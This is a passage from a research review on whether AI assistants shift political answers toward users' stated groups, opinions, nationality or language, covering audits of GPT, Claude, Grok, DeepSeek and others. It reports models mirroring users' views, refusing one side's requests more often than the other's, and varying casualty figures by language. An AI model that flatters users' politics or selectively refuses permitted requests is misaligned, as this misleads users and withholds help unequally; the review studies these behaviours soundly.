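A party label matters most for a user who disagrees with the party. An assistant might give a conservative who favours a higher minimum wage an answer suited to conservatives, or one suited to supporters of a higher minimum wage. Fu and colleagues varied the user's group and opinion separately, so they can distinguish between the two.

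The experiments began with 450 policy dilemmas on the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy. For each one, GPT-4.1 wrote a short invented news item with evidence for both sides. In one example, the government breaks up a large technology company, and then the number of start-ups rises by 40% and cloud services become 18% more expensive. The tested model then commented on the news in up to 200 words. The user's group was one of nine types of American voter that Pew identified in 2021, and the user's opinion was a first-person argument for the left or the right.

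All 13 models shifted towards the politics of the group described, even when the user had expressed no opinion. On a 20-point scale, the gap between a model's furthest left and furthest right shifts across the groups ranged from about 4 points for Mistral Small 3.2 to almost 16 for Kimi K2.5. That is 20% to 79% of the scale, compared with 15% to 37% in POLI-SHIFT.

The prompt probably accounts for part of that difference. It told the model that it was providing "an analysis for a user whose background is provided below", followed by a full paragraph about the user's group. A model could reasonably take this as a request to make the analysis relevant to that reader. The paragraph also included the group's opinions. For example, the description of the group Pew calls Faith and Flag Conservatives says that 75% of them favour military strength over diplomacy, and some of the dilemmas concern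 military spending and the use of force. On those questions, the description came close to telling the model what the user thought. The results therefore show how far models' answers can shift when a detailed profile accompanies a request for analysis.

This criticism affects the negative correlation (−0.76) between models' responses to the group and to the opinion less than it affects the sizes of the shifts, because every model received the same prompts. The position of the information in the prompt does not fully explain the correlation either. The researchers normally put the group description in the system prompt and the opinion in the user's message. When they moved the group description to the message for Qwen3-32B, and the opinion to the system prompt for Llama 3.3 70B, both signals still had an effect. With only 13 models, however, the exact ranking is uncertain.

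Telling a model both the user's group and the user's opinion shifted it less than the sum of the two separate effects. For each model, the researchers added the average shifts caused by the group alone and by the opinion alone. These sums ranged from 6.6 to 10.5 points, but the shift with both was only 3.8 to 7.1 points, close to the larger of the two separate effects. Some of the shortfall comes from the method. The averages ignore direction, so random variation inflates both parts of the sum, and a group and an opinion that point in opposite directions should cancel. Yet even when they pointed the same way, the combined shift averaged only 5.4 to 6.4 points. Learning the user's politics therefore seems to add little once a model has adapted to the user's opinion.

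When the user's political group and opinion conflicted, the models sometimes moved toward the group's side. When a user described as a committed conservative argued for the left, gpt-oss-120B moved 6.8 points to the right, and Kimi K2.5 also moved right. Kimi is the more doubtful example because it tended to move against the user's opinion anyway, so a left-wing argument alone would have pushed it rightward. Where the group does outweigh the opinion, the assistant responds to what conservatives usually think and overlooks what this user has just said.

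More extreme labels did not always produce larger shifts. Six of the 13 models shifted less for Faith and Flag Conservatives than for the more moderate Committed Conservatives, by between 1.2 and 4.0 points. Fu and colleagues noticed that, in their answers, the affected models analyzed the group from the outside instead of adopting its outlook. This may be because a pollster's category sounds less like a description of a real person.

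The three AI judges also recorded how answers were slanted, which slant scores don't show. They flagged 18% of answers for treating one position as the only defensible one when the model had no information about the user, 30% when it had the group description, 38% when it had the opinion, and 49% when it had both. The share of answers that left out one side's facts rose in the same order, from 9% to 20%, 28% and 39%. A group description could therefore shift the overall position considerably while most answers still looked balanced, which makes this kind of side-taking harder for a user to notice.

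The judges agreed moderately with human readers (r = 0.63), but the researchers measured this only on answers to users who had stated both a group and an opinion, the hardest condition to judge. Agreement may be better in the other conditions.

### Giving the assistant politics of its own

Fu and colleagues also examined whether giving a model a political persona makes it harder for a user to sway. They told five of the models to adopt the outlook of a left-wing, centrist or right-wing Pew group and then repeated the tests.

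The persona changed the model's starting position. It accounted for between 11% and 25% of the variation in the models' positions, and in three of the five models it mattered more than the user's group. But whether a model had a persona made almost no difference to how far the user then moved it, explaining at most 1.3% of the variation in the size of the shift. For example, an assistant playing a conservative starts further to the right, but a left-wing user still moves it left by about the usual distance.

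The centrist persona, however, was a kind of voter called Stressed Sideliners, rather than an instruction to treat users equally. Telling a model to ignore the user's politics might work better, but this experiment did not test that.

### Policy positions and political opponents

Most of these experiments measure an assistant's position on policy. They show that a Republican and a Democrat can get different answers about taxes or immigration, but very little about how the assistant would describe the other party's voters to each of them. An assistant could mirror a Republican's views on every policy and still be courteous and accurate about Democrats, or stay neutral on taxes while agreeing with each user that the other side is dishonest. As Brewer found with ethnic groups, attachment to one's own side and hostility to the other can vary independently, so policy scores are a poor substitute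 for testing hostility directly.

Such a test could describe a politician who accepts an undisclosed gift, change only the politician's party, and ask the assistant on behalf of users from both parties how serious the offence is. Or it could ask for a description of a typical Democratic voter and score the answer for contempt. The multiple-choice format that Törnberg and Schimmel used, and that POLI-SHIFT used for its biographies, cannot capture contempt. Fu and colleagues collected full written answers, but their judges scored political slant, not how the answers portrayed the user's opponents. Conversational audits such as Timoneda's are closer to ordinary use because the assistant can explain itself, hedge or decline over several turns.

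## Experiments on who gets an answer: football supporters and political users

Suppose a Reds supporter asks an assistant to draft a complaint to the league about Blues fans, and the assistant writes a good one. A Blues supporter then asks for the same complaint about Reds fans, and the assistant replies that it can't take sides between clubs. The second reply is neutral when read alone, but the assistant has helped only the Reds supporter.

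An assistant that refuses to write texts for one side more often than for the other is taking sides, because it is withholding help. Refusals to answer a question such as "Who was to blame?" are harder to interpret, because an answer might contradict the user. For example, an assistant that answers only Blues supporters, but blames the Blues every time, is not favouring them.

### Political requests that GPT-3.5 refused

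For *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024), Li, Chen and Saphra sent more than 225,000 requests in June 2024 to GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In each conversation, an invented user introduced themselves in about five sentences and then made a request. GPT-3.5 also wrote the introductions, five for each identity. The political requests called for drastic left-wing or right-wing policies, such as disarming the police or arming teachers. GPT-4o then labelled a reply as a refusal if it did not do what the user asked, even if it only changed the subject politely.

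GPT-3.5 refused 44% of conservative requests from conservative users and 76% of those from liberal users. It refused 68% of liberal requests from conservative users and 40% of those from liberal users. The model thus refused each kind of request about 30 percentage points more often when the user was from the other side. The gap was much wider for some requests. For example, the model refused to write a policy for arming all school staff in 37 of 50 attempts by liberals and in none of 50 by conservatives.

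These gaps are probably larger than ordinary users would have seen. Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial users, which removed every request on which the user's identity made no difference. The introductions also contained opinions. One conservative user, for example, believed in "defending the rights of the unborn", so a later request about abortion touched on a view the user had already stated. Users' politics made no significant difference when they asked for restricted information, such as how to make a fake account look legitimate, so the model was not stricter with one party's supporters on every kind of request.

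### From a football team to a political party

Li and colleagues also simulated fans of every team in the National Football League, the top American football league. GPT-3.5 refused Los Angeles Chargers fans most often in every category of request. It refused them 5% more than it refused Philadelphia Eagles fans on requests for restricted information, 7% more on right-leaning requests and 10% more on left-leaning ones.

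The gap runs in the same direction for left-leaning and right-leaning requests, so inferred politics can't easily explain it. The wording of the introductions may explain part of it, since only five paragraphs represented each team. Refusal rates for restricted information sometimes differed significantly between two sets of introductions for the same ethnic group, although refusal rates for political requests did not.

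A second result shows more clearly that the model treated fandom as a cue to politics. For fans of each team, the researchers calculated GPT-3.5's refusal rate on every request, then correlated these rates with the average rates for declared conservatives and for declared liberals. Each team's score was the conservative correlation minus the liberal one, so a higher score means that the model treated the team's fans more like conservatives. Across teams, the score had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican the real fan base was (p = 0.02), so the politics of the fan base accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation between teams (0.42² ≈ 0.18). The model's refusals for fans of the Dallas Cowboys, who have one of the most conservative fan bases, followed much the same pattern as its refusals for declared conservatives.

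Some of this could be geography, with the model responding to Dallas instead of the Cowboys. Los Angeles and New York each have two teams, which allows a small check. Among fans who identify with a party, 47% of Rams fans and 41% of Chargers fans are Republicans, compared with 40% of Jets fans and 38% of Giants fans. GPT-3.5 treated the fans of the more Republican team as more conservative in both cities, but random guessing would get both right one time in four.

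These experiments don't test whether GPT-3.5 favors a fan's club over its rivals, because the requests had nothing to do with football and no fan asked about a rival. For example, nobody asked it to judge a disputed call between the Cowboys and the Eagles, who are longtime rivals.

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) gave the model, rather than the user, a favourite team. Terry trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B, a Chinese open-weight model, on just under 100 short exchanges each, in which a user asked for the model's favourite sports team. One copy learned to name teams from the American South, and the other to name teams from coastal states.

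Terry expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal copy more liberal. On nine political questions, both copies' answers moved away from the original model's, but they were mostly similar to each other and didn't clearly lean toward either party. The copies also became less coherent. When asked to explain a rating on abortion, the coastal copy replied, "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". The training may have damaged the model, so the result is weak evidence about what models associate with sports teams, and it doesn't show how they treat fans.

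A search of research preprints and the wider web found no experiment that asks an assistant the same question on behalf of supporters of two rival clubs. Such a test would be easy to run by asking about a disputed penalty and changing only which club the user supports. Govindarajan and colleagues matched fans' comments to the state of the game, and researchers could use a similar record to check when an assistant's account of a match departs from the facts. Abusive posts about football clubs have caused public incidents, but they are not controlled comparisons.

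### Six assistants and 7,500 conversations

The test with political users was much fuller. In July 2026, before collecting the data, Timoneda registered the plan for an audit of six systems: GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, Grok 4.3 from xAI, Gemma 4 31B from Google, Mistral Small 3.2 24B, and DeepSeek V4 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, which POLI-SHIFT tested. The Gemini app may behave differently from Gemma, which is Google's open-weight model.

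Each conversation followed a script. The user said hello, explained why the topic was on their mind, expressed a view over several messages and thanked the assistant. For example, a strongly conservative user ended by saying that abortion should be "completely illegal, no exceptions". The user then asked, "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer, without hinting at the answer they wanted. On abortion, Catalan independence and climate change, users held one of five positions, from strongly on one side to strongly on the other. There were two kinds of user for a question about Nazism and three for one about pineapple on pizza. On every topic, Timoneda also included a user who revealed nothing before asking. There were 50 conversations for each combination of system, topic and user, or 7,500 in total.

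These users state opinions on the topic but never name a party or a group. The audit therefore can't show how a label alone would affect the answers, although its users reveal their politics more naturally than someone who announces, "As a conservative Republican".

Timoneda sorts systems into five types, according to whom they answer and whether the answer depends on the user.

| Type | Whom it answers | Does its position depend on the user? |
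|---|---|---|
| Engager | Most users | Yes |
| Fixed position | Most users | No |
| Abstainer | Few or none | No |
| Conditional engager | Few | Yes |
| Selective abstainer | Some kinds of user more than others | It may or may not |

Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first decided whether each answer took a position and then scored that position from 0 to 10. Both judges were also among the systems tested, but the main results hold using either one alone. Mirroring is the number of points the answer moves towards the user for each step along the five levels, measured as the slope of a line fitted to the scores. A slope of 1 predicts a 4-point gap between the two most extreme users.

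### Abortion

On the abortion scale, 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases. The columns for liberals and conservatives refer to the users with the strongest views.

| System | Refused overall | Answered liberals | Answered conservatives | Mirroring per step | Answers behind the slope | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 90% | 76% | 0.79 | 649 | Engager |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | 5% | 35% | 0.30 | 65 | Selective abstainer |
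| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 24% | 14% | 0.73 | 122 | Conditional engager |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 26% | 16% | 1.53 | 178 | Conditional engager |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 31% | 9% | 0.43 | 135 | Conditional engager |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 0% | 0% | none | 0 | Abstainer |

GPT-5.5 provides the firmest evidence of mirroring because it nearly always answered. Its first answer to a user who had revealed nothing averaged 6.79, which leans towards legal abortion. The average rose about 1.6 points to 8.40 for strongly liberal users and fell about 2.0 points to 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Timoneda considers this unequal treatment, since liberals got strong agreement and conservatives got a compromise. But that difference reflects GPT-5.5's initial lean, since it moved at least as far for conservatives as for liberals.

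The three conditional engagers answered much less often, and their positions differed. Mistral's averages were on the liberal side for every group, from 6.65 to 8.35. Grok's ranged from 0.07 for strong conservatives to 4.05 for strong liberals, so even the liberals got somewhat restrictive answers. DeepSeek gave liberal answers to every group except strong conservatives, to whom it expressed almost total opposition to abortion (0.09, based on roughly two dozen answers).

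GPT-5.5, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservatives more often than liberals. Grok's refusals varied between groups of users, although the line fitted to them is flat. By GPT-5.5's count, Grok took a position in 33% of its answers to moderate conservatives but only 7% of its answers to undecided users.

Claude was the only system that answered conservatives more often. It took a position in 48 of 139 answers to strong conservatives and in 5% or less of its answers to anyone else. Some of those 48 answers favoured legal abortion and others opposed it, and on average they were moderate. The evidence therefore doesn't show that Claude took these users' side, although it did treat them differently. That unequal treatment is still hard to reconcile with Anthropic's published commitment to political neutrality, which OpenAI has also made.

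Whether a reply counts as an answer or a refusal can also depend on a few words. Timoneda counts "I think both sides have real merit" as a position, because the assistant presents it as its own view, but counts a list of each side's arguments as a refusal. A user might well see little difference between the two. In a pilot test on an earlier GPT model, a human coder scored 555 answers that the AI judges would have left out, nearly all because they counted as refusals. The coder placed 347 at the exact midpoint and 208 slightly on the side of legal abortion, so some replies that count as refusals may still favor one side.

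### How much can a few answers show?

When a system answers some users more often than others, the conversations it answers in may not be comparable across groups. Claude answered strong conservatives about seven times as often as strong liberals. If it answers liberals only in unusual conversations, the difference between the two groups' averages combines the effect of the users' views with the effect of those conversations.

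Timoneda checked for this with a method called Lee bounds, which assumes that whenever Claude would answer a liberal, it would also answer a conservative in the same situation. Under that assumption, Claude would also have given a liberal an answer in only about one in seven of the cases where it answered a conservative, and nobody knows which ones. The method therefore estimates the gap between the two kinds of user twice, once without the highest-scoring six-sevenths of the answers to conservatives and once without the lowest-scoring six-sevenths. The true gap should lie between the two estimates.

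Claude's gap is between −0.4 and 4.6 points, which is consistent with either no mirroring or a great deal of it. The ranges for the other systems are entirely above zero: 3.5 to 3.7 points for GPT-5.5, 3.3 to 4.6 for Grok, 7.8 to 8.4 for DeepSeek and 1.2 to 2.2 for Mistral, though random error could bring Mistral's lower figure close to zero.

A harsher test assigns every refusal whichever extreme score would most reduce the measured mirroring. On abortion, only GPT-5.5 passes, so the evidence for DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral depends on the assumption behind the Lee bounds. Failing doesn't show that the mirroring was false, because the test is close to impossible to pass for a system that refuses three-quarters of the time.

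### Taking sides before the question

Some of the systems that declined to take a position when asked directly had already leaned toward the user's side in earlier replies. In an analysis outside the registered plan, the two judges scored the replies to the user's own statements about abortion, with 5 meaning no lean. By the user's final summary, DeepSeek's replies averaged 2.92 for strong conservatives and 6.91 for strong liberals, and Mistral's averaged 3.65 and 8.26.

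Claude's replies scored close to the midpoint until the strong conservative's last message, when their score fell to 2.97. Every one of those last replies argued for exceptions, such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, to a user who wanted none. They still scored low because the scoring rules give a 2 or 3 to a reply that accepts a ban with narrow exceptions, even if it disagrees with the user. Grok moved in the opposite direction from its strongly liberal users, telling them the law should restrict abortion (3.49).

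### Catalan independence

In the closest test of rival territorial loyalties, the question was whether Catalonia should leave Spain. The most extreme users were a unionist who would vote only for parties that defend Spanish unity and an independence supporter who would vote only for parties that back independence. Scores run from 0 (strongly unionist) to 10 (strongly pro-independence).

| System | Refused overall | Average for strong unionists | Average for strong independence supporters | Mirroring per step | Answers behind the slope |
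|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 2.80 | 6.95 | 1.16 | 737 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35% | 1.74 | 9.81 | 2.25 | 510 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 75% | 2.94 | 7.39 | 1.25 | 164 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70% | 1.38 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 212 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | too few | too few | 0.51 | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | none | none | none | 0 |

DeepSeek gave the two sides almost opposite answers, and its slope is the largest on any contested topic in the audit. The results for both DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 hold under even the harshest test of missing answers. GPT-5.5's first answer to a user who had revealed nothing averaged 6.09, so its answers moved about 3.3 points for strong unionists and 0.9 for strong supporters of independence. The limit of the scale can't fully explain this difference, because the top was almost 4 points above GPT-5.5's starting position.

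DeepSeek and Mistral also took positions more often when the user persisted. DeepSeek did so in 19% of its replies to the first question, but in 95% or more once the user pressed. Mistral's rate rose from 1% to 13% and then 61%. Both would have seemed cautious in an audit that used only the first question.

Grok took sides mainly through refusals. It answered 56% of questions from strong unionists and 62% from moderate ones, compared with 36% from moderate supporters of independence and 5% from strong ones. Its answers to every group were unionist on average. The Lee bounds for the gap between its answers to strong unionists and to strong supporters of independence run from −0.9 to 1.4 points, so there is no good evidence that Grok changed its position to suit the user.

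Claude's slope of 0.51 is statistically significant, but it rests on ten answers, too few to be reliable. Claude refused at least 97% of the time whatever the user's view, so its type changed with the topic from selective abstainer to abstainer. DeepSeek's type also changed, from conditional engager to engager. How a system treats users on one dispute does not reliably predict how it treats them on another.

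Timoneda's users never said whether they were Catalan, and the conversations were in English. A user who said only "I'm from Barcelona", or who wrote in Catalan, would hint at their group without stating the answer they wanted. In the scoring, an answer that defers to Spain's constitution counts as leaning unionist, a judgement that not everyone would accept.

### Pizza, climate change and Nazism

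All six systems shifted their answers towards the user's opinion of pineapple pizza. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favour), the slopes for the first answer imply that answers to lovers and haters of the topping differed by between 3.4 points (Mistral) and 8.7 points (Grok). Timoneda concludes that restraint on politics is a policy rather than an inability to adapt. The test rules out inability, but it can't show whether a developer chose the restraint or it emerged from training.

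Models did not always keep following the user's taste when pressed. GPT-5.5's slope on pizza was 2.56 for the first answer but 1.22 across all three, because it mostly said yes to pineapple when the user demanded a yes or no.

On climate change, four systems gave nearly the same answer to everyone. Their average answers to strong sceptics and to users who strongly accepted the science differed by less than 0.2 points on a scale where 10 means that the change is mainly human-caused and a serious threat. Gemma expressed the same view, but it took a position in only 52% and 58% of its answers to the two groups of sceptics, compared with at least 96% for other users.

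Grok answered every user, but its answers varied with the user's views on climate science. Its average score was 6.78 for strong sceptics and 8.35 for users who strongly accepted the science. It sided outright with the two sceptical groups in 22% and 31% of its answers to them, calling the warming mostly natural or the threat exaggerated. A supplementary test on vaccine safety found a similar pattern, although only one judge scored it. Grok's answers to strong and moderate vaccine sceptics averaged 5.21 and 3.71 out of 10.

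In the corrected scores, every system condemned Nazism, whether the user was neutral or thought that history judges the Nazis too harshly. Most systems answered only "Yes" when pressed on whether Nazism was evil. The judges saw the answer without the question and often gave it 0 or 5, so Timoneda rescored these replies as full condemnation.

### Guns, a subject the user never raised

After the questions on abortion, the user asked the assistant to guess their politics and then asked whether people should have free access to guns. The user had said nothing about guns, so an assistant could tailor its answer only by inferring the user's wider political outlook. This part of the audit comes closest to testing whether assistants take their user's side.

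Only Grok's answers followed the user's inferred politics. When it took a position on guns, it replied with a bare "Yes" in 16 of 46 answers to strong opponents of abortion and in none of 119 answers to users who supported abortion rights. The fitted slope is less certain than these counts. It is significant when averaged over both judges but not when Claude is the only judge, because Claude gave a bare "Yes" and a bare "No" the same score of 5. The preceding guess about the user's politics may also have prompted the effect, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary conversations.

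GPT-5.5's answers on abortion differed by more than 3 points between users at the two extremes, but its answers on guns averaged 5.67 for strong opponents of abortion and 5.52 for strong supporters of abortion rights. It had enough information to infer these users' politics. In the minority of conversations where it agreed to guess, it placed the opponents at 0.33 and the supporters at 8.44 on a scale from conservative to liberal. Here it accommodated the opinion the user had stated, but not the rest of that side's views. In the experiments by Törnberg and Schimmel, an explicit party label shifted the older GPT-5's answers a long way on many issues. The difference may come from the cue, the model or the wording of the questions, which no experiment has yet varied separately.

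### Two releases of Grok

Timoneda had also saved 250 conversations about abortion with Grok 3 from February 2026 that used the same script. These can be compared with the July conversations with Grok 4.3, with GPT-5.5 as the only judge.

| User | Grok 3 answered | Grok 3 average | Grok 4.3 answered | Grok 4.3 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
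| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

Grok 3 agreed emphatically with strong liberals and hardly ever answered strong conservatives, whose average is based on only two replies. Grok 4.3 answered conservatives far more often and no longer gave strong liberals the answer they favoured. Timoneda describes this as accommodation that now works only for conservatives. Strong liberals, moderate liberals and moderate conservatives each received at least 20 answers from each release. The gap between the two furthest apart, strong liberals and moderate conservatives, fell from 7.3 points to 0.8. Grok therefore took sides between these two groups much less than before, while its answers became more restrictive overall.

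An audit that scored refusals as 5 would have missed nearly all of this, because the two releases average 5.10 and 4.72 by that method. The data can't show whether xAI intended the change. Nobody can repeat the Grok 3 half of the comparison, because xAI no longer offers that model.

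## Experiments on national, ethnic and religious conflicts

In Timoneda's audit, users who wanted Catalonia to leave Spain explained their views over several messages. People who ask an assistant about a war often reveal much less. They may only mention where they come from or write in their own language. Researchers have tested both cues and found that a stated nationality barely shifts answers in a consistent direction. The language of the question can shift them a lot, but probably for reasons that have little to do with the user's loyalties.

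### Saying where the user comes from

The main test in *Poli-Bias* swaps the aggressor and the target in invented violations of international law. It gives the model no information about the user, so it measures leanings that don't depend on who the user is. Abboud and colleagues found that all seven open-weight models they tested treated countries in armed conflict or political tension less evenly than invented countries or peaceful pairs such as France and Germany. When a pair of answers favoured one side, it favoured South Korea over North Korea 89% of the time, Israel over Iran 89% of the time and Ukraine over Russia 86% of the time. The answers did not reliably favour either side between China and Taiwan or between Israel and Palestine.

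For the nationality test, the researchers took both versions of 128 of these tasks and added an opening line that described the user as "a law student", a law student from the aggressor country, or a law student from the target country. Suppose the scenario has Russia attacking Ukraine. The pair of answers scores +1 if the answer to the Russian student is clearly kinder to Russia than the answer to the Ukrainian student, −1 if it is clearly less kind, and 0 if there is no clear difference. The index is the average over 256 pairs, so a model that always sided with the user's country would score 1.

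The last two columns of the table compare each student with one who names no country, using the same scale. Positive numbers again mean a shift towards the user's country.

| Model | Index | Pairs shifted towards user's country | Pairs shifted away | Student from aggressor country | Student from target country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.12 | 21% | 9% | 0.18 | −0.05 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 0.11 | 33% | 23% | −0.10 | 0.02 |
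| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.06 | 21% | 15% | 0.16 | −0.06 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.05 | 20% | 14% | 0.05 | −0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.05 | 12% | 7% | −0.04 | 0.02 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.05 | 26% | 21% | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.03 | 23% | 20% | 0.06 | 0.06 |

All seven indices are positive, which hints at a slight general tendency, but only the one for Qwen3.5-397B is statistically significant. Both Qwen models also gave a significantly milder analysis to a student from the aggressor country than to one who named no country. No model was significantly harsher on the aggressor when the student came from the country under attack. For the Qwen models, this looks more like tact towards someone whose country is accused than general loyalty to the user's side, though the study can't confirm this.

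The answers to the two students differed considerably, by 2.1 points (GPT-OSS-120B) to 4.2 points (MiniMax) on the 15-point inconsistency scale. Much of this is chance variation, since a trivial change to the prompt's opening line moved these two models' answers by 1.4 and 3.1 points. Across all seven models, changing the user's nationality moved answers roughly 0.3 to 1.1 points more than the trivial change did, though the two changes were tested on different samples of prompts. Nearly a quarter of MiniMax's pairs moved against the user's country, yet it would have looked the most partisan of the seven in a study that measured only how much the answers changed.

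The fixed leans were much larger than the average nationality index of 0.07. *Poli-Bias* uses the same rule to decide which country an answer favours, so subtracting the share of pairs that favour one country from the share that favour the other puts its main results on the same scale. The lean towards South Korea over North Korea is 0.64, the lean towards Ukraine over Russia is 0.59, and the average across all 16 rivalries is 0.27. A Russian and a Ukrainian who asked the same model these questions in English would mostly both get answers that lean towards Ukraine.

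These results differ sharply from those of the experiments on party labels, and the choice of models does not fully explain the difference. Mistral Small 3.2, which scores 0.05 here, gave very different answers to unionists and independence supporters in Timoneda's conversations about Catalonia, where users had stated their opinions. Nationality is much weaker evidence of what someone thinks than a stated opinion or a label like "conservative Republican", which describes a set of political views. A law student from Russia, for example, may well oppose the war.

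The design may also have kept the effect small. A law student who asks for a classification under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, sounds like someone who wants the correct legal answer. The result might be different for a grieving user who asks who is to blame for a real attack. In half of the tasks, the model had to argue for a specified side, which left it less freedom to tailor its position. The researchers also switched off the models' reasoning or set it to low, whereas in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests the reasoning models moved furthest towards conservative users.

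### Asking in the language of one side

*This Land is {Your, My} Land* (Li, Haider and Callison-Burch, 2023) introduced BorderLines, a set of questions about 251 disputed territories. Each question asks which country a territory belongs to and offers the rival claimants as options. The researchers asked a model the questions in English and in the claimants' languages, 49 languages in all.

Of the territories, 161 are each controlled by a single country. GPT-4 named the controlling country in 76.9% of its answers when asked in that country's language, and in 63.2% when asked in the language of another claimant. When asked about Crimea, it answered "Russia" in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. But it assigned Taiwan to the Republic of China in both the traditional characters used in Taiwan and the simplified ones used on the mainland, and it assigned the Golan Heights to Israel in both Hebrew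 and Arabic.

The gap of 13.7 percentage points grew to 20.3 when the researchers told GPT-4 to begin its answer with "As a citizen of" the country whose language it was using. It shrank to 6.9 points when they told it to begin with "As a UN peacekeeper". Both phrases gave the model a persona, so the results don't show how it would treat a user who was a citizen or a peacekeeper. They do show that GPT-4 could produce either claim in either language, and that a few words in the prompt could affect which one it gave. On territories without a single known controller, the peacekeeper phrase made GPT-4's answers less consistent across languages, with agreement falling from 65.6% to 56.3%.

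Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025), in *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, randomly selected 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinians and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurds from a database of armed conflicts. They asked GPT-3.5, in both the attacker's language and the language of the people attacked, how many people each strike had killed, and repeated every question 50 times.

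GPT-3.5's death estimates were on average 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model also denied that a strike had happened, or described a different event, about seven times as often in Hebrew as in Arabic, and did so frequently in Turkish but never in Kurdish. Counting these replies as zero deaths widens the average gap to more than 50%.

The descriptions also differed. When the question was only what had happened in an Israeli strike, the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones, and the Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones. A smaller test on GPT-4, with ten strikes from each conflict, found differences in the same direction. Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are long obsolete.

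### Different users or different texts?

An Israeli and a Palestinian who compared these answers could reasonably suspect the model of taking each user's side. But the gap could also come from differences between the Hebrew and Arabic texts in the training data. In that case, a Palestinian who wrote in Hebrew would get the low figure too.

Several details in the airstrike study favour this explanation. When asked in Turkish about a Turkish airstrike, GPT-3.5 often replied that 13 Turkish soldiers had died in a cave. This appears to be a garbled account of the killing of 13 Turkish captives by the Kurdish militant group PKK in 2021. Steinert and Kazenwadel searched a news archive and found a Turkish report giving a death toll for only one of the 50 Turkish strikes. Because the model had so little information about the strike itself, it seems to have substituted an event that Turkish sources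 covered heavily.

The results for Israeli strikes give another reason for doubt, because GPT-3.5's death tolls were higher than those in Arabic news reports even when the question was in Hebrew. Deference to Israeli users would not explain an inflated figure well, though it could still account for part of the gap between the two languages.

Base models provide a cleaner test of whether the language gap comes from training to satisfy users, because they have only learned to predict text. In the BorderLines experiments, the larger BLOOM base model named the controlling country in 71.6% of answers in that country's language and 36.9% of answers in a rival's language. After further training to follow instructions, the figures were 67.1% and 48.9%. The gap therefore existed before the model became an assistant, and the extra training roughly halved it. That training used worked examples rather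 than human preferences, so the comparison doesn't show what effect preference training would have.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared the base and chat versions of seven models from American, French and Chinese companies. In English, French and Chinese, each model read about a clash between two countries and had to choose which had acted more justifiably. They measured the model's preference in log-odds, where 0 is neutral and 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of a country.

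Switching from English to Chinese moved all seven base models towards China, by 0.32 on average. If later training taught models to defer to a presumed Chinese user, the chat versions should have moved much further. They moved by 0.52 on average, but two of the seven moved the other way, and the difference between the base and chat versions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.66). These results are not good evidence that assistant training makes models side with the people whose language they are using, though seven pairs of models are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

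The chat version of Mistral 7B, made in France, may be an exception. It disfavoured France in English (−1.46) and favoured it in French (+0.45). But the two scores are hard to compare, because the model put only 9% of its probability on the two permitted answers in English and 60% in French.

Training texts explain the effect of language better than they explain the fixed leans that models in this study already show in English. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China (−0.15), while the chat version favoured it by 2.91, or about 18 to 1. After the first stage of training, six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice test doesn't reveal.

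A model's lean toward one country can also outweigh the effect of the user's language. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, asked five models about four disputes between South Korea, China and Japan, in Korean, Chinese, Japanese and English. On the three disputes that involve Korea, Bllossom, a small model trained mainly for Korean, took Korea's side in 7 of 12 answers in Korean, 8 in Chinese, 7 in Japanese and 9 in English. Another dispute was over the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which China and Korea both claim as part of their history. On that question, the Chinese model Qwen1.5 took China's side in three of four answers in Chinese and three of four in Korean, and it never took Korea's side in either language.

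When nothing was in dispute, the same models more often gave answers that matched the country where the question's language is spoken. When Qwen1.5 was asked in Japanese for facts about "your country", such as its dialling code, its answers fitted Japan 47% of the time and China 11% of the time. The evidence on disputes is thin, because it comes from one answer to each of 16 questions per language, and these models are small and old. It suggests that a Japanese speaker asking a Korean model about a Korean–Japanese dispute may not get the Japanese position.

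### Separating language from loyalty

An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the user's language and stated nationality independently. The death tolls below are invented to show what a model might give for the same Israeli airstrike under each explanation.

| Explanation | Hebrew, Israeli user | Hebrew, Palestinian user | Arabic, Israeli user | Arabic, Palestinian user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
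| The model learned different texts in each language | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| The model sides with the user | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

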